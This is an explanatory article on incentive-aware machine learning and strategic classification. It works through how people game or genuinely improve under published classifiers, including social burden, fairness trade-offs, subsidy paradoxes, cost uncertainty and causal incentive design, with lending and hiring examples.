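# Incentive-aware machine learning: classifiers that change whether people qualify

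## What happens when people respond to the classifier that judges them?

Incentive-aware machine learning is the study of decision rules for people who react to them. The rule is usually a classifier, a procedure that takes facts about a person and returns a yes or a no. A bank, university or employer fits it to records of past cases. Standard fitting methods assume that future applicants will resemble past ones. That assumption may not hold when applicants want a yes and know, or can guess, what produces it, because they then have a reason to change the facts the classifier uses. Often these changes only make applicants look more qualified, and the classifier becomes less accurate. Sometimes applicants actually become more qualified, in which case the classifier has changed the fact it predicts.

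The *decision-maker* is whoever chooses and publishes the classifier, such as a lender, an employer or a public agency. An *agent* (a term from economics) is the person or firm being classified, who wants a favourable decision. *Features* are what the decision-maker can observe about an agent, such as a credit score, a number of bank cards or an exam mark. The *label* is what the classifier tries to predict, such as whether an applicant will repay, and a positive label means that the agent is qualified. Old records contain both features and labels, but the decision-maker has only the features for a new applicant.

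### The order of play

Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, a survey of the field, sets out the standard model as a game with a fixed sequence of moves:

1. Each agent starts with some true features, which the decision-maker has not seen.
2. The decision-maker commits to a rule and publishes it.
3. The agent reads the rule and decides which features to present, changing some of them at a cost.
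4. The decision-maker applies the rule to the features that the agent presents.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and cannot take the move back. The decision-maker therefore needs a rule that works well on the behaviour it provokes, which may be quite unlike that in the old records.

In step 3 the agent weighs the value of the decision against the cost of the change. If $x$ stands for the agent's true features, $\hat{x}$ for the features the agent presents and $f$ for the rule, the agent's net benefit is

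$$u(x,\hat{x};f)=\text{value}(\hat{x};f)-\text{cost}(x,\hat{x}).$$

The *best response* is the $\hat{x}$ that makes this number largest. Often the best response is to change nothing, either because the agent already passes or because passing isn't worth the changes it would require.

The value term has two common forms. In one, the agent gains a fixed amount, called the *stakes*, from being accepted, and nothing more for passing by a wide margin. In the other, the value rises with the score, as it would for a borrower whose interest rate falls a little with every point, and the agent keeps raising its score until the next point would cost more than it is worth. The cost term varies more. In many models, it depends on the distance between the old features and the new ones. In others, each state an agent can be in has a cost, and moving to a new state costs the difference, so a household with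 50 books pays for 50 more to become a household with 100. A few models have no costs and only list which changes are possible.

Researchers using this model usually assume that the decision-maker knows what agents value and how burdensome changes are for them, and lacks only their starting points. They also usually assume that agents know the rule exactly. Podimata defends this second assumption as a way to study the worst case, but concedes that it is far from reality.

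### A lender with a cut-off of 600

Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a credit score of 600 or more. Approval is worth 1 to each applicant, and each added point costs 0.01 in the same unit. An applicant with a score of 570 adds 30 points at a cost of 0.30, for a net gain of 0.70. An applicant at 520 adds 80 points at a cost of 0.80 and still gains 0.20. For an applicant at 480, reaching 600 would cost 1.20, more than approval is worth, so the applicant stays at 480 and the lender rejects them.

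An applicant with exactly 500 points breaks even by moving up to 600, so the modeller has to decide whether such applicants move. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which gave the original form of the problem its name, assumes they stay where they are. Later authors often let them move. Under that convention, everyone with 500 to 599 points goes up to exactly 600, because further points would cost money and bring no benefit. The lender then approves everyone who began with 500 or more, even though the published cut-off is 600.

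Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove the general version for scores that add up several features, each with its own weight. Let $\beta$ be the stakes, $w_j$ the weight of feature $j$ (never negative), and $\alpha_j$ the cost of raising that feature by one unit. Then the agents who move are exactly those whose score lies below the cut-off by no more than

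$$\beta\cdot\max_j \frac{w_j}{\alpha_j},$$

and every one of them lands on the cut-off. For the lender this gives 1 × 1/0.01, or 100 points.

The formula contains a maximum because each agent changes only the feature that raises their score most per unit of cost. Suppose applicants can gain points by opening another credit card, at a cost of 0.01 per point, or by paying off debt, at 0.02 per point. All the movers will open a card. If a refinancing scheme cut the cost of paying off debt to 0.005 per point, the same people would all pay off debt instead, and the band of movers would widen to 200 points. In both cases, agents consider only what the points cost them, not whether the change makes them more likely to repay.

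The lender cares only about repayment. Suppose that in past records, 60% of applicants with a score of 520 repaid their loans, compared with 80% of those with a score of 600. An applicant who uses a trick to climb from 520 to 600 still has a 60% chance of repaying, so the lender has approved someone it meant to turn down. If the applicant raised the score by paying off debt, and having less debt makes people better able to repay, that chance may now be 80%. Shrivastava and colleagues distinguish these cases with two definitions of error. One compares the decision with the label the agent had before responding, and the other compares it with the label the agent has afterwards. Approving an applicant who moved from 520 to 600 can therefore be a mistake under the first definition and correct under the second.

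Their own model makes the optimistic assumption that people who reach 600 are as likely to have a positive label as people who were at 600 all along. That is plausible for debt and much less so for credit cards. If the lender records only the score, it cannot tell from the application data which case it is in, because both kinds of applicant show up with a score of 600. The band below the cut-off empties and a spike appears at 600, whatever the movers did to get there. Repayment records provide some evidence, but only months or years later, and only about the people who got a loan.

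More detailed records would not necessarily help. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that screens job applicants partly by their open-source contributions. Skilled engineers may simply be more inclined to contribute, in which case a candidate who contributes more to get hired is no more skilled than before. Or contributing may make people more skilled. Past data would show a correlation between contributions and skill either way, so Miller and colleagues define improvement in terms of cause and effect.

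### False reports, useless changes and real improvement

An applicant can respond by lying, for example by inventing a job or inflating an income. The lie changes neither their true features nor their label. Checking documents is the natural defence.

Checking whether information is accurate does not prevent gaming through real changes that leave the label unchanged. In Podimata's example, a borrower opens an extra credit card, which raises their score without making them more creditworthy. Hardt and colleagues open with school admissions. The number of books in a child's home correlates strongly with success at school, but if an admissions office used it, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads. An inspector would only confirm that the books were there. Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as conduct that is "not dishonest or against the rules" but brings an advantage nobody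 intended. Miller and colleagues instead define *gaming* as any response that changes the decision or the score without changing the label. Their definition also includes lies, and is more useful for a decision-maker who cares about repayment.

Another response is *improvement*, which makes the label itself better. A borrower can improve by paying off debt, and a student can improve by studying.

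Real behaviour does not always fit such neat categories. Daniel Koretz, who writes about educational testing, distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) borrows his list. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for three of the seven: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. Cheating is at the other extreme. Reallocation, alignment and coaching fall in between, and how much a pupil learns from them presumably depends on the test and the coach.

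Some responses are bad in a way that neither word covers. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child welfare risk score that includes a family's past use of public services. Families who fear a high score may avoid food stamps or public housing they need. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" usually means a response that is bad from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over the rules used to judge them.

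### Where the problem came from

The worry is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast changes the economy it describes and so undermines itself. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts this history at length. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Later writers turned this into what is now called Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

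Economists meanwhile studied hidden effort, where an employer or insurer sees results but not conduct. For example, people with full insurance may take less care, and the insurer cannot watch every careless act (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examined jobs with several tasks or several dimensions, using the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores as an illustration. Holmström later said, in remarks reported by MIT Sloan, that teachers paid this way may neglect things that are hard to measure, such as creativity. The lender faces a similar problem, but its rule must also sort people and be learned from data.

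Computer scientists first studied the problem in spam filtering, where early models treated the filter and the spammer as players in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that this fits admissions badly, since the student and the college both benefit when a good college admits a good student. Their model, which appeared at a conference in 2016, is the publish-then-respond game described above. Its decision-maker tries to predict the label that agents had *before* they responded, so every response counts as gaming, and the task is to build a classifier that withstands it. The name *strategic classification* still usually refers to this version.

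Research turned towards improvement around 2018. Miller and colleagues credit the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky with drawing essentially the modern distinction that year, and find traces of it in 1997 work on lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan then asked which rules lead people to put in the kind of effort the decision-maker wants, rather than how to make a rule whose results effort cannot change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a more general theory of predictions that influence what they predict, with strategic classification as a special case.

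### Counting mistakes and comparing groups

Points may cost more in one group than in another, and groups may start from different places, so a response to a classifier can also change how the groups fare against each other. The usual measures all come from counting. Take 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, before anyone has responded to anything:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, approved | 40 | 16 |
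| Qualified, rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified, approved | 5 | 8 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 45 | 72 |

The *qualification rate*, also called the base rate or prevalence, is the share of a group with a positive label. It is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The *true positive rate* is the share of qualified applicants whom the lender approves, which is 80% in both groups (40 out of 50 in A and 16 out of 20 in B). The *false positive rate* is the share of unqualified applicants whom the lender approves, which is 10% in both groups (5 out of 50 in A and 8 out of 80 in B).

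*Demographic parity* means equal approval rates. The lender in the table violates it by approving 45% of group A and 24% of group B. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue that demographic parity is a poor test because a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. A lender who predicted repayment perfectly would also fail it whenever the groups' qualification rates differ. They propose *equal opportunity*, which requires equal true positive rates, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. *Error-rate balance*, which they call equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. The lender in the table meets both equal opportunity and error-rate balance.

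The classifier fails on *predictive parity*, which holds when approved applicants are equally likely to be qualified in every group. In group A, 40 of the 45 approved applicants (89%) are qualified, compared with 16 of 24 (67%) in group B. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when qualification rates differ between groups, a classifier that approves some unqualified people in each group cannot have both predictive parity and error-rate balance.

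Suppose ten of the rejected, unqualified applicants in group B now reach the cut-off. If they did it by gaming, the lender approves 18 of the group's 80 unqualified applicants, the false positive rate rises from 10% to 22.5%, and only 47% of the group's approved applicants are qualified. If all ten became qualified, the group's qualification rate rises from 20% to 30%, its false positive rate rises only to about 11% (8 of 70), and 76% of its approved applicants are qualified. Group B's approval rate is 34% in both cases, so an auditor who checked only demographic parity would see the gap between the groups shrink from 21 points to 11 but could not tell whether the ten newly approved applicants were likely to repay their loans.

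## What does it cost to guard against gaming, and who pays?

The lender that published a cut-off of 600 approved everyone who started with 500 points or more. It can correct this by raising the cut-off. Suppose for simplicity that everyone who starts with 600 or more would repay, that nobody below 600 would, and that climbing has no effect on repayment. Applicants will climb at most 100 points. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 700, only people who start at 600 or more will reach it, so the lender sorts everyone correctly. But an applicant who starts at 650, who would have passed the old cut-off without doing anything, now has to spend 0.50 to get the same loan.

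### The most accurate rule after everyone has responded

Raising the cut-off by the distance people can climb is the simplest case of the approach in Hardt and colleagues. If $h(x)$ is the fixed label of an agent with features $x$, and $\Delta_f(x)$ is the agent's best response to a rule $f$, the decision-maker looks for the rule that maximises

$$\Pr\left[h(x)=f(\Delta_f(x))\right],$$

which is the chance that the decision an agent gets after responding matches that label.

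How hard this rule is to find depends on the costs. The easy case is the one in which each state has its own price, as with the household that buys more books. Hardt and colleagues call such costs *separable*. In the basic version,

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;g(y)-g(x)\},$$

where $g$ is the price of a state. An agent who wants to be accepted moves to the accepted state with the lowest price, whatever else is true of that state. A rule may accept thousands of different profiles, but only the cheapest of them matters, because everyone who can afford it gets in. So any rule, however intricate, lets in the same people as some plain rule of the form "accept if $g$ is at least $t$". The decision-maker only has to find $t$, which it can do by trying out thresholds on a sample of labelled cases. Hardt and colleagues prove that a moderate number of cases is enough to get, with high probability, as close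 as one likes to the best accuracy any rule could achieve. This holds even if the true labels follow a pattern that no fast algorithm could learn.

One drawback of this simple model is that the best robust rule weights features by how much they cost to change. Suppose a school looks at books and hours of tutoring, and that a book costs 10 and an hour of tutoring 50. The rule then gives an hour of tutoring five times the weight of a book, even if the two predict success at school equally well. The model also implies that a family could trade five books for an hour of tutoring at no cost. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects more generally that, under separable costs, a move between any two profiles must be free in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic.

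Without such a structure, the problem becomes much harder. Each profile the decision-maker accepts admits a different group, made up of everyone who can reach that profile, and the decision-maker has to find the best combination of profiles. Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting very close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. This holds even if costs behave like ordinary distances and the decision-maker already knows everyone's label. If an agent's cost is the minimum of $k$ separable cost functions, a version of the threshold method still works, but its running time grows exponentially with $k$. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the general problem as computationally intractable.

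### What qualified applicants pay

Accuracy is the only thing this approach maximises. The applicant at 650 who spends 0.50 doesn't appear in the formula at all, since the lender approves them in the end. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proposed a measure that does count such people. The *social burden* of a rule is the average cost that qualified agents would have to pay to be accepted:

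$$B(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x')\;\middle|\;y=1\right].$$

The average includes qualified people who already pass, whose cost is zero, and people for whom passing would cost more than it is worth.

Suppose the lender has one applicant at each score from 400 to 799, so that 200 are qualified and 200 are not:

| Published cut-off | Unqualified applicants approved | Social burden |
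|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 (those from 500 to 599) | 0 |
| 650 | 50 (those from 550 to 599) | 0.06 |
| 700 | 0 | 0.25 |

Raising the cutoff from 600 to 650 prevents 50 bad loans and adds about 13 units to the total burden on qualified applicants. Raising it from 650 to 700 prevents another 50 bad loans but adds about 38 units, because more people have to raise their scores, and by larger amounts.

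Milli and colleagues prove that accuracy and burden rise together under fairly broad conditions. They assume that moving to features that indicate a higher chance of being qualified takes effort or money, that bigger moves take more, and that moving down takes neither. Every rule then has the same effect as a cut-off on that chance. As the decision-maker raises the cut-off, accuracy increases up to the robust cut-off and falls after it, while the burden never falls. So any rule that is more accurate than the one the decision-maker would use if they ignored gaming also places a higher burden on qualified people. The robust rule has the highest burden of all the cut-offs worth considering.

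They recommend a compromise that depends on the setting. A university might drop an entrance test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test improves admissions only slightly. A decision-maker might also tighten a rule gradually, since people need time to learn how to game it. As an example, Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap methods of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

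The proof assumes that agents know the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) lets the decision-maker leave open which of several possible rules it will use. In one example, on data that a simple rule could separate cleanly, a rule that ignored gaming was 62.9% accurate with a very low burden, and the standard robust rule was 88.4% accurate with a very high one. With three possible rules, accuracy was 99.2% and the burden was very low. One favourable example is little evidence of how often this would work, but it suggests that the trade-off results partly from full disclosure.

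### Two groups and one cut-off

A second group of applicants might have the same spread of scores but face a cost of 0.02 per point instead of 0.01, perhaps because they have less spare money or less time to find out how scores work. Their burden would be twice as high at every cut-off, at about 0.13 against 0.06 at 650, and 0.50 against 0.25 at 700. Milli and colleagues call this difference the *social gap*. If one group's costs are $\kappa$ times the other's and the two groups' qualified members have the same features, the gap is $(\kappa-1)$ times the burden on the low-cost group, so it grows whenever that burden does.

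A gap can also arise when costs are equal, if qualified members of one group tend to look less qualified. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful applicants who are not native speakers. These careful applicants start further from the cut-off than native speakers who are no better at the job. Milli and colleagues prove that raising the cut-off widens the gap in this case too, for a broad class of costs.

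They found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Among people who repaid their debts, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. When the researchers assumed that raising a score by one point costs everyone the same, the gap grew as the cut-off rose, at every cost per point they tried. The scores and repayment records are real, but the costs and responses come from the model. The data therefore support the claim about which group would face higher costs, but they don't measure anyone's actual costs.

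Higher costs also change who gets a loan, because members of the high-cost group will climb only 50 points. With a cut-off of 700, the lender gets every decision right in the low-cost group but rejects qualified members of the high-cost group who start between 600 and 649. With a cut-off of 650, it gets every decision right in the high-cost group but accepts unqualified members of the low-cost group who start between 550 and 599. With a cut-off of 675, it makes 25 mistakes of each kind.

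No sensible cut-off lies outside this range. Below 650, the lender would accept unqualified people from both groups, and raising the cut-off to 650 would remove some of those mistakes without adding any. Above 700, the lender would reject qualified people from both groups, and lowering the cut-off to 700 would help in the same way. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that this holds generally when a decision-maker must use one rule for everybody and one group has higher costs. Under any sensible rule, the only people wrongly accepted are from the low-cost group, and the only people wrongly rejected are from the high-cost group. With several features, they prove this for costs that rise in a straight line. The decision-maker in their model already knows both groups' costs exactly, so better data on costs would not remove the errors. Knowing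 who belongs to which group would allow a separate rule for each, which would remove them, but the law often forbids separate rules for groups such as races or sexes.

The lender in the example makes 50 mistakes wherever it puts the cut-off between 650 and 700. Hu and colleagues show that this tie is typical when costs are linear, scores are evenly spread, the groups are the same size and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Anything that breaks the tie determines who bears the mistakes. If the low-cost group is larger, or if a bad loan costs the lender more than a lost customer, the lender will choose 700, and every mistake will then be turning away a qualified person in the high-cost group.

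The choice of cut-off also affects the fairness measures. At 650 both groups have a true positive rate of 100%, so the lender satisfies equal opportunity, but the false positive rate is 25% in the low-cost group and zero in the other. At 700 both false positive rates are zero, but the true positive rate is 100% in the low-cost group and 75% in the other. Error-rate balance fails at both cut-offs, and a lender that tried to enforce it would change people's incentives to game.

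### Why a subsidy can leave everyone worse off

Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the high-cost group's costs, to make costs more equal, can backfire. Suppose the lender has set the cut-off at 650, perhaps because the high-cost group is slightly larger. It still makes about 50 bad loans to the low-cost group. It would like to avoid these by raising the cut-off, but it would then lose good customers from the high-cost group.

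The lender now offers to pay half of what members of the high-cost group spend on points. A point costs them 0.01 instead of 0.02, and they can climb 100 points, just like everyone else. The lender no longer has a reason to keep the cut-off low, so it raises it to 700. This is what qualified applicants pay before and after:

| Starting score | High-cost group, before | High-cost group, after | Low-cost group, before | Low-cost group, after |
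|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 625 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 650 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 675 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No qualified applicant pays less than before, and most of those below 700 pay more, including the people who receive the subsidy. They were already getting loans, and the lower price per point doesn't make up for the extra points they now need. In the low-cost group, unqualified applicants lose the loans they used to get. The lender avoids about 50 bad loans and pays about 50 units in subsidies, so it gains if a bad loan costs it more than a loan is worth to a borrower.

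In Hu and colleagues' main example, features run from 0 to 1 and the decision-maker chooses the subsidy and cut-off that suit it best. It pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cut-off from 0.398 to 0.546. It now rejects some qualified members of that group whom it accepted before. Hu and colleagues prove only that there are cases in which no candidate gains and some in both groups lose. They don't establish how common such cases are, though their further examples with linear costs show that one can arise without strange assumptions.

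The harm comes from the higher cut-off. If the lender had started at 700, the same subsidy would have got the qualified people between 600 and 649 approved and halved what the rest of their group paid. Hu and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker can avoid the paradox by continuing to classify people as it did before. For this lender, that must mean keeping the cut-off at 650, because at 700 the high-cost group keeps all its approvals but pays more for them.

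They also show that both groups and the decision-maker can be better off, on average, if nobody can game at all. If scores were fixed, the lender could use a cut-off of 600 and make no mistakes in either group, and applicants would spend nothing on gaming. All these results concern subsidies for gaming, and the analysis is different for subsidies that support real improvement.

### When the lender misjudges its applicants

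The cut-off of 700 works only if the lender knows that a point costs exactly 0.01 and everybody responds perfectly, and neither is likely. If a point actually costs 0.008, applicants can climb 125 points, and the lender accepts unqualified people starting at 575 to 599. If it costs 0.0125, they can climb only 80, and the lender rejects qualified people starting at 600 to 619.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study decision-makers who must commit to one rule and cannot learn from trial and error, as may happen in financial regulation or education. They prove that, for any error in the assumed costs, there is some population on which a rule that would have been perfect under those costs does no better than guessing. That population is an artificial worst case, but they also find large losses with ordinary bell-shaped data, particularly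 when there are many features. This is because the distance people can move depends on one divided by the cost, so the same error matters more when the cost is low. Mistaking a cost of 0.009 for 0.010 changes the distance from 111 points to 100, while mistaking 0.001 for 0.002 changes it from 1,000 to 500.

Assuming a very low cost of gaming doesn't solve the problem. A lender that assumed 0.008 would publish a cut-off of 725, and if the true cost were 0.0125, it would turn away all the qualified applicants with starting scores from 600 to 644. Robust rules rely on qualified people raising their scores too, so overestimating how far people can raise them is also a mistake.

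Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose listing every plausible cost and choosing the rule whose worst result across that list is least bad. If the cost is between 0.008 and 0.0125, the lender should publish a cutoff of about 702. With one applicant at each score, it then makes at most 23 mistakes, compared with 25 at 700 and 45 at 725. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also give efficient algorithms for doing this with many features at once. The guarantee holds only if the true cost is on the list, and it weakens as the list grows. Costs may also shift in response to the lender's own decisions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) builds this shift into the set of costs that the decision-maker guards against.

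The other assumption, that everyone responds perfectly, implies that nobody should score just below a cut-off and many people should score right at it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that American credit scores from 2003 show no such gap or spike, although lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for their best rates. Restaurant ratings on Yelp also don't jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. The credit evidence is weakened by the fact that lenders may use different cut-offs and consider other information, but the scores still don't fit a model in which everyone responds perfectly to a single cut-off.

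The best cut-off depends on how many applicants try to change their scores. Suppose 60% of the lender's applicants never try. A cut-off of 700 then rejects 60 qualified people who didn't raise their scores, while the old cut-off of 600 accepts 40 unqualified people who did. The old cut-off is now more accurate, and it places no burden on anybody. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general version of this for decisions based on a single score. They compare all populations in which people never put more into changing their scores than acceptance is worth to them, and never lose out when the cut-off falls. Under mild further conditions, a population of perfect responders leads to the highest optimal cut-off and the highest social burden. A lender that assumes perfect responses when people are less calculating therefore loses accuracy and burdens qualified applicants unnecessarily.

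A lender that refits its rule to each year's applicants may not settle on one cut-off either. When the cut-off is 700, the only people left between 600 and 699 are those who don't respond to it. All of them are qualified, so the lender lowers the cut-off when it refits, and the gaming starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if any share of the population doesn't respond and the rest respond perfectly, no cut-off is stable under this kind of refitting.

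They propose a model of *noisy response*, in which each agent aims at a slightly wrong cut-off, so some overshoot and others spend money but still fall short. This smooths out the spike and restores a stable cut-off. In their simulations, noisier responses lowered both the best cut-off and the social burden.

### The case for guarding anyway

Few people would object to guarding against gaming because it burdens spammers. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where a spammer can evade a filter by removing a link to malicious software, but doing so defeats the purpose of the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even with only a rough estimate of how hard it is to game the filter, and even when there was little gaming. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) makes a similar case for guarding against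 gaming when institutions hand out resources, because malicious applicants can divert them from the people they are meant for. Milli and colleagues are concerned about the burden on applicants, but they also see a reason to guard against gaming in disaster relief. People who need aid may find it very hard to prove that they do, but every payment to someone who games the rule ties up money that others need.

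Ignoring gaming can therefore hurt honest applicants as well. Suppose the lender has only enough money for 200 loans, which is the number of qualified applicants in the low-cost group. If it keeps the cut-off at 600 and draws lots among those who pass, some people below 600 will still find it worth climbing, and each applicant who passes has about a 73% chance of a loan. Qualified applicants lose 0.27 on average, slightly more than the 0.25 they would lose under a cut-off of 700. The lottery spreads the loss equally among them, whereas under a cut-off of 700 someone who starts with 600 points loses the full value of the loan by climbing and someone with 750 loses nothing.

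A higher cut-off is a poor defence against outright lies because it gives the right answers only if qualified applicants lie too. Someone with 650 points who refuses to invent an income gets rejected. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) acknowledges that robust rules in general can force people who would never have gamed the system to either game it or be misclassified, and that research has yet to find an adequate solution.

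When applicants game the score by lying, the lender can instead make lying more costly. If document checks doubled the cost of a false point to 0.02, nobody in the low-cost group would fake more than 50 points, the robust cut-off would fall to 650, and the burden would drop from 0.25 to about 0.13. If the checks caught every lie and applicants had no other way to game the score, the lender could return the cut-off to 600.

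## How can gaming be told apart from genuine improvement?

A lender can check documents to confirm that a borrower paid off a debt, but the documents don't show whether paying it off made the borrower more likely to repay a new loan. That depends on how the same person would have behaved with the debt still outstanding. Miller and colleagues therefore describe a response as an *intervention*, the term in causal inference for setting one quantity to a new value and letting the consequences follow. They compare the agent's label after the intervention with the label the same agent would have had without it.

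Let $X$ be an agent's original features, $Y$ the original label and $\Delta(X,f)$ the features the agent chooses in response to a rule $f$. The label after the response is $Y_{X:=\Delta(X,f)}$, and the improvement that the rule brings about is the average change:

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{X:=\Delta(X,f)}-Y\right].$$

If 60 of a lender's 100 applicants would repay without the rule and 68 would repay after responding to it, $I(f)$ is 0.08. $I(f)$ is the same kind of quantity that a medical trial measures for a drug, except that the treatment is exposure to the rule.

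Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if $I(f)$, the average change in the label, is above zero, and gaming if it isn't. A rule that lowers the average label therefore counts as encouraging gaming, although gaming usually means that the label doesn't change. Because $I(f)$ is an average, a rule can pass this test while making some people less qualified. Miller and colleagues also define improvement separately for agents with given starting features, so a decision-maker can look for people whom a rule harms.

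### Do contributions build skill or only reveal it?

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the software company that screens applicants by their open-source contributions, the two candidate graphs are skill → contributions and contributions → skill.

Suppose the company measures contributions and skill in standard deviations from the average and finds a correlation of 0.8. If both follow a bell curve and are linearly related, the two graphs can produce the same records. Under either graph, people whose contributions are one unit above average have skill 0.8 units above average. But if a candidate adds one unit of contributions to get the job, their skill rises by 0.8 units under the second graph and not at all under the first.

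### Why it isn't enough to use only causal features

If the company did know the graph, it might decide to use only causal features, the ones that change the label when an agent changes them. But whether a feature is causal is a poor guide to the incentives it creates, because people's responses also depend on how much effort or money each change takes.

Miller and colleagues give an example with a feature $X$ that affects the label $Y$, which in turn affects a second feature $Z$. In the hiring case, $X$ could be programming practice, $Y$ skill and $Z$ contributions, so that practice builds skill and skill leads to contributions. The company rewards only contributions, at one unit of value per unit. Let the matrix of costs be

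$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so that raising practice by $a$ and contributions by $b$ costs

$$\tfrac12\left(1.25a^2-ab+b^2\right).$$

The middle term is negative, which means that doing both together costs less than the two changes would cost separately. Perhaps people who have been practising find it easier to write code that a project will accept. A candidate can compare the best plan that leaves practice alone with the best plan overall:

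| | Contributions only | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Change in practice | 0 | +0.5 |
| Change in contributions | +1 | +1.25 |
| Reward | 1 | 1.25 |
| Cost | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Net benefit | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Change in skill | 0 | +0.5 |

The candidate does both, and skill rises by 0.5, although the company rewards only a feature that has no effect on skill. If the off-diagonal entries were zero, the candidate would not change how much they practice, and the same rule would produce pure gaming. If they were +0.5, practice would make contributing harder, so the candidate would practice less and become less skilled. The company's old records would look the same in all three cases, because costs only matter once people respond.

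Rewarding a feature that improves outcomes can also backfire, if acquiring it changes other behaviour. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives the invented example of a car insurer that sees whether customers own their car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Being able to ride a motorcycle lowers expected accident costs by one unit, as does each unit of defensive driving. But learning to ride also makes people more reckless, which takes two units off their defensive driving. An insurer that rewards the licence, the only causal feature it can see, therefore raises its customers' expected accident costs by one unit. Rewarding car ownership lowers those costs by two units, because although ownership has no direct effect on accidents, people who buy a car drive more carefully to protect it.

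### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that any method for designing good incentives would also reveal what causes what, so the decision-maker can't avoid the causal problem.

A hypothetical program takes past data and a description of how hard each quantity is to change, and either returns a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. To learn whether contributions build skill, the company gives the program its data and a made-up description in which people can change their contributions effortlessly but changing anything else is too hard. If contributions build skill, some rule will raise skill by getting people to change their contributions, so the program returns one. If skill instead affects contributions, changing contributions can't affect skill, and the program reports that no rule exists. By repeating this for every pair of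 directly linked quantities, the company could recover the whole causal graph.

Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as finding the direction of every causal arrow, which generally cannot be done from past data. The proof assumes that the company knows which quantities are linked. It also assumes that wherever one quantity affects another, some change to the first raises the average of the second. This second assumption holds in a large class of models where each quantity is a function of its causes plus independent noise, but it can fail. For example, if the label is a feature multiplied by a random number that averages zero, changing the feature changes how much the label varies but leaves its average at zero.

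Miller and colleagues prove a similar result about costs. Milli and colleagues had proved that accuracy and social burden rise together, assuming that costs increase with an agent's chance of being qualified. In causal terms, a change then costs something only if it makes the agent more qualified. Writing down such costs correctly already requires the causal knowledge, because people can move a feature in either direction for free only if it doesn't affect the label.

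These results rule out designing good incentives without any causal reasoning, which may be one reason why sensible-looking schemes fail. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive, though it sounds as if it should. They stress that the results are not hardness results in themselves, because a decision-maker who knows the causes, or can find them by experiment, can still design good incentives.

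### Each published rule as an experiment

Shavit and colleagues reply that a decision-maker has more than past data. It can publish a rule, see how people respond and record what happens to them. The car insurer could begin with a period in which none of the three features affects the premium, and then reward each one in turn:

| Feature rewarded | Change in customers' safety |
|---|---|
| Car ownership | +2 |
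| Minivan | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | −1 |

The insurer then weights the features in proportion to these changes to make customers as safe as possible, rewarding ownership and penalising the licence half as strongly. The gain in safety is about 2.24, compared with 2 under a rule of the same overall strength that rewards only ownership. The insurer doesn't need to know why ownership makes people safer, or even that defensive driving matters. The procedure takes one more round than there are features, and the insurer can run the rounds at the same time on separate groups of customers.

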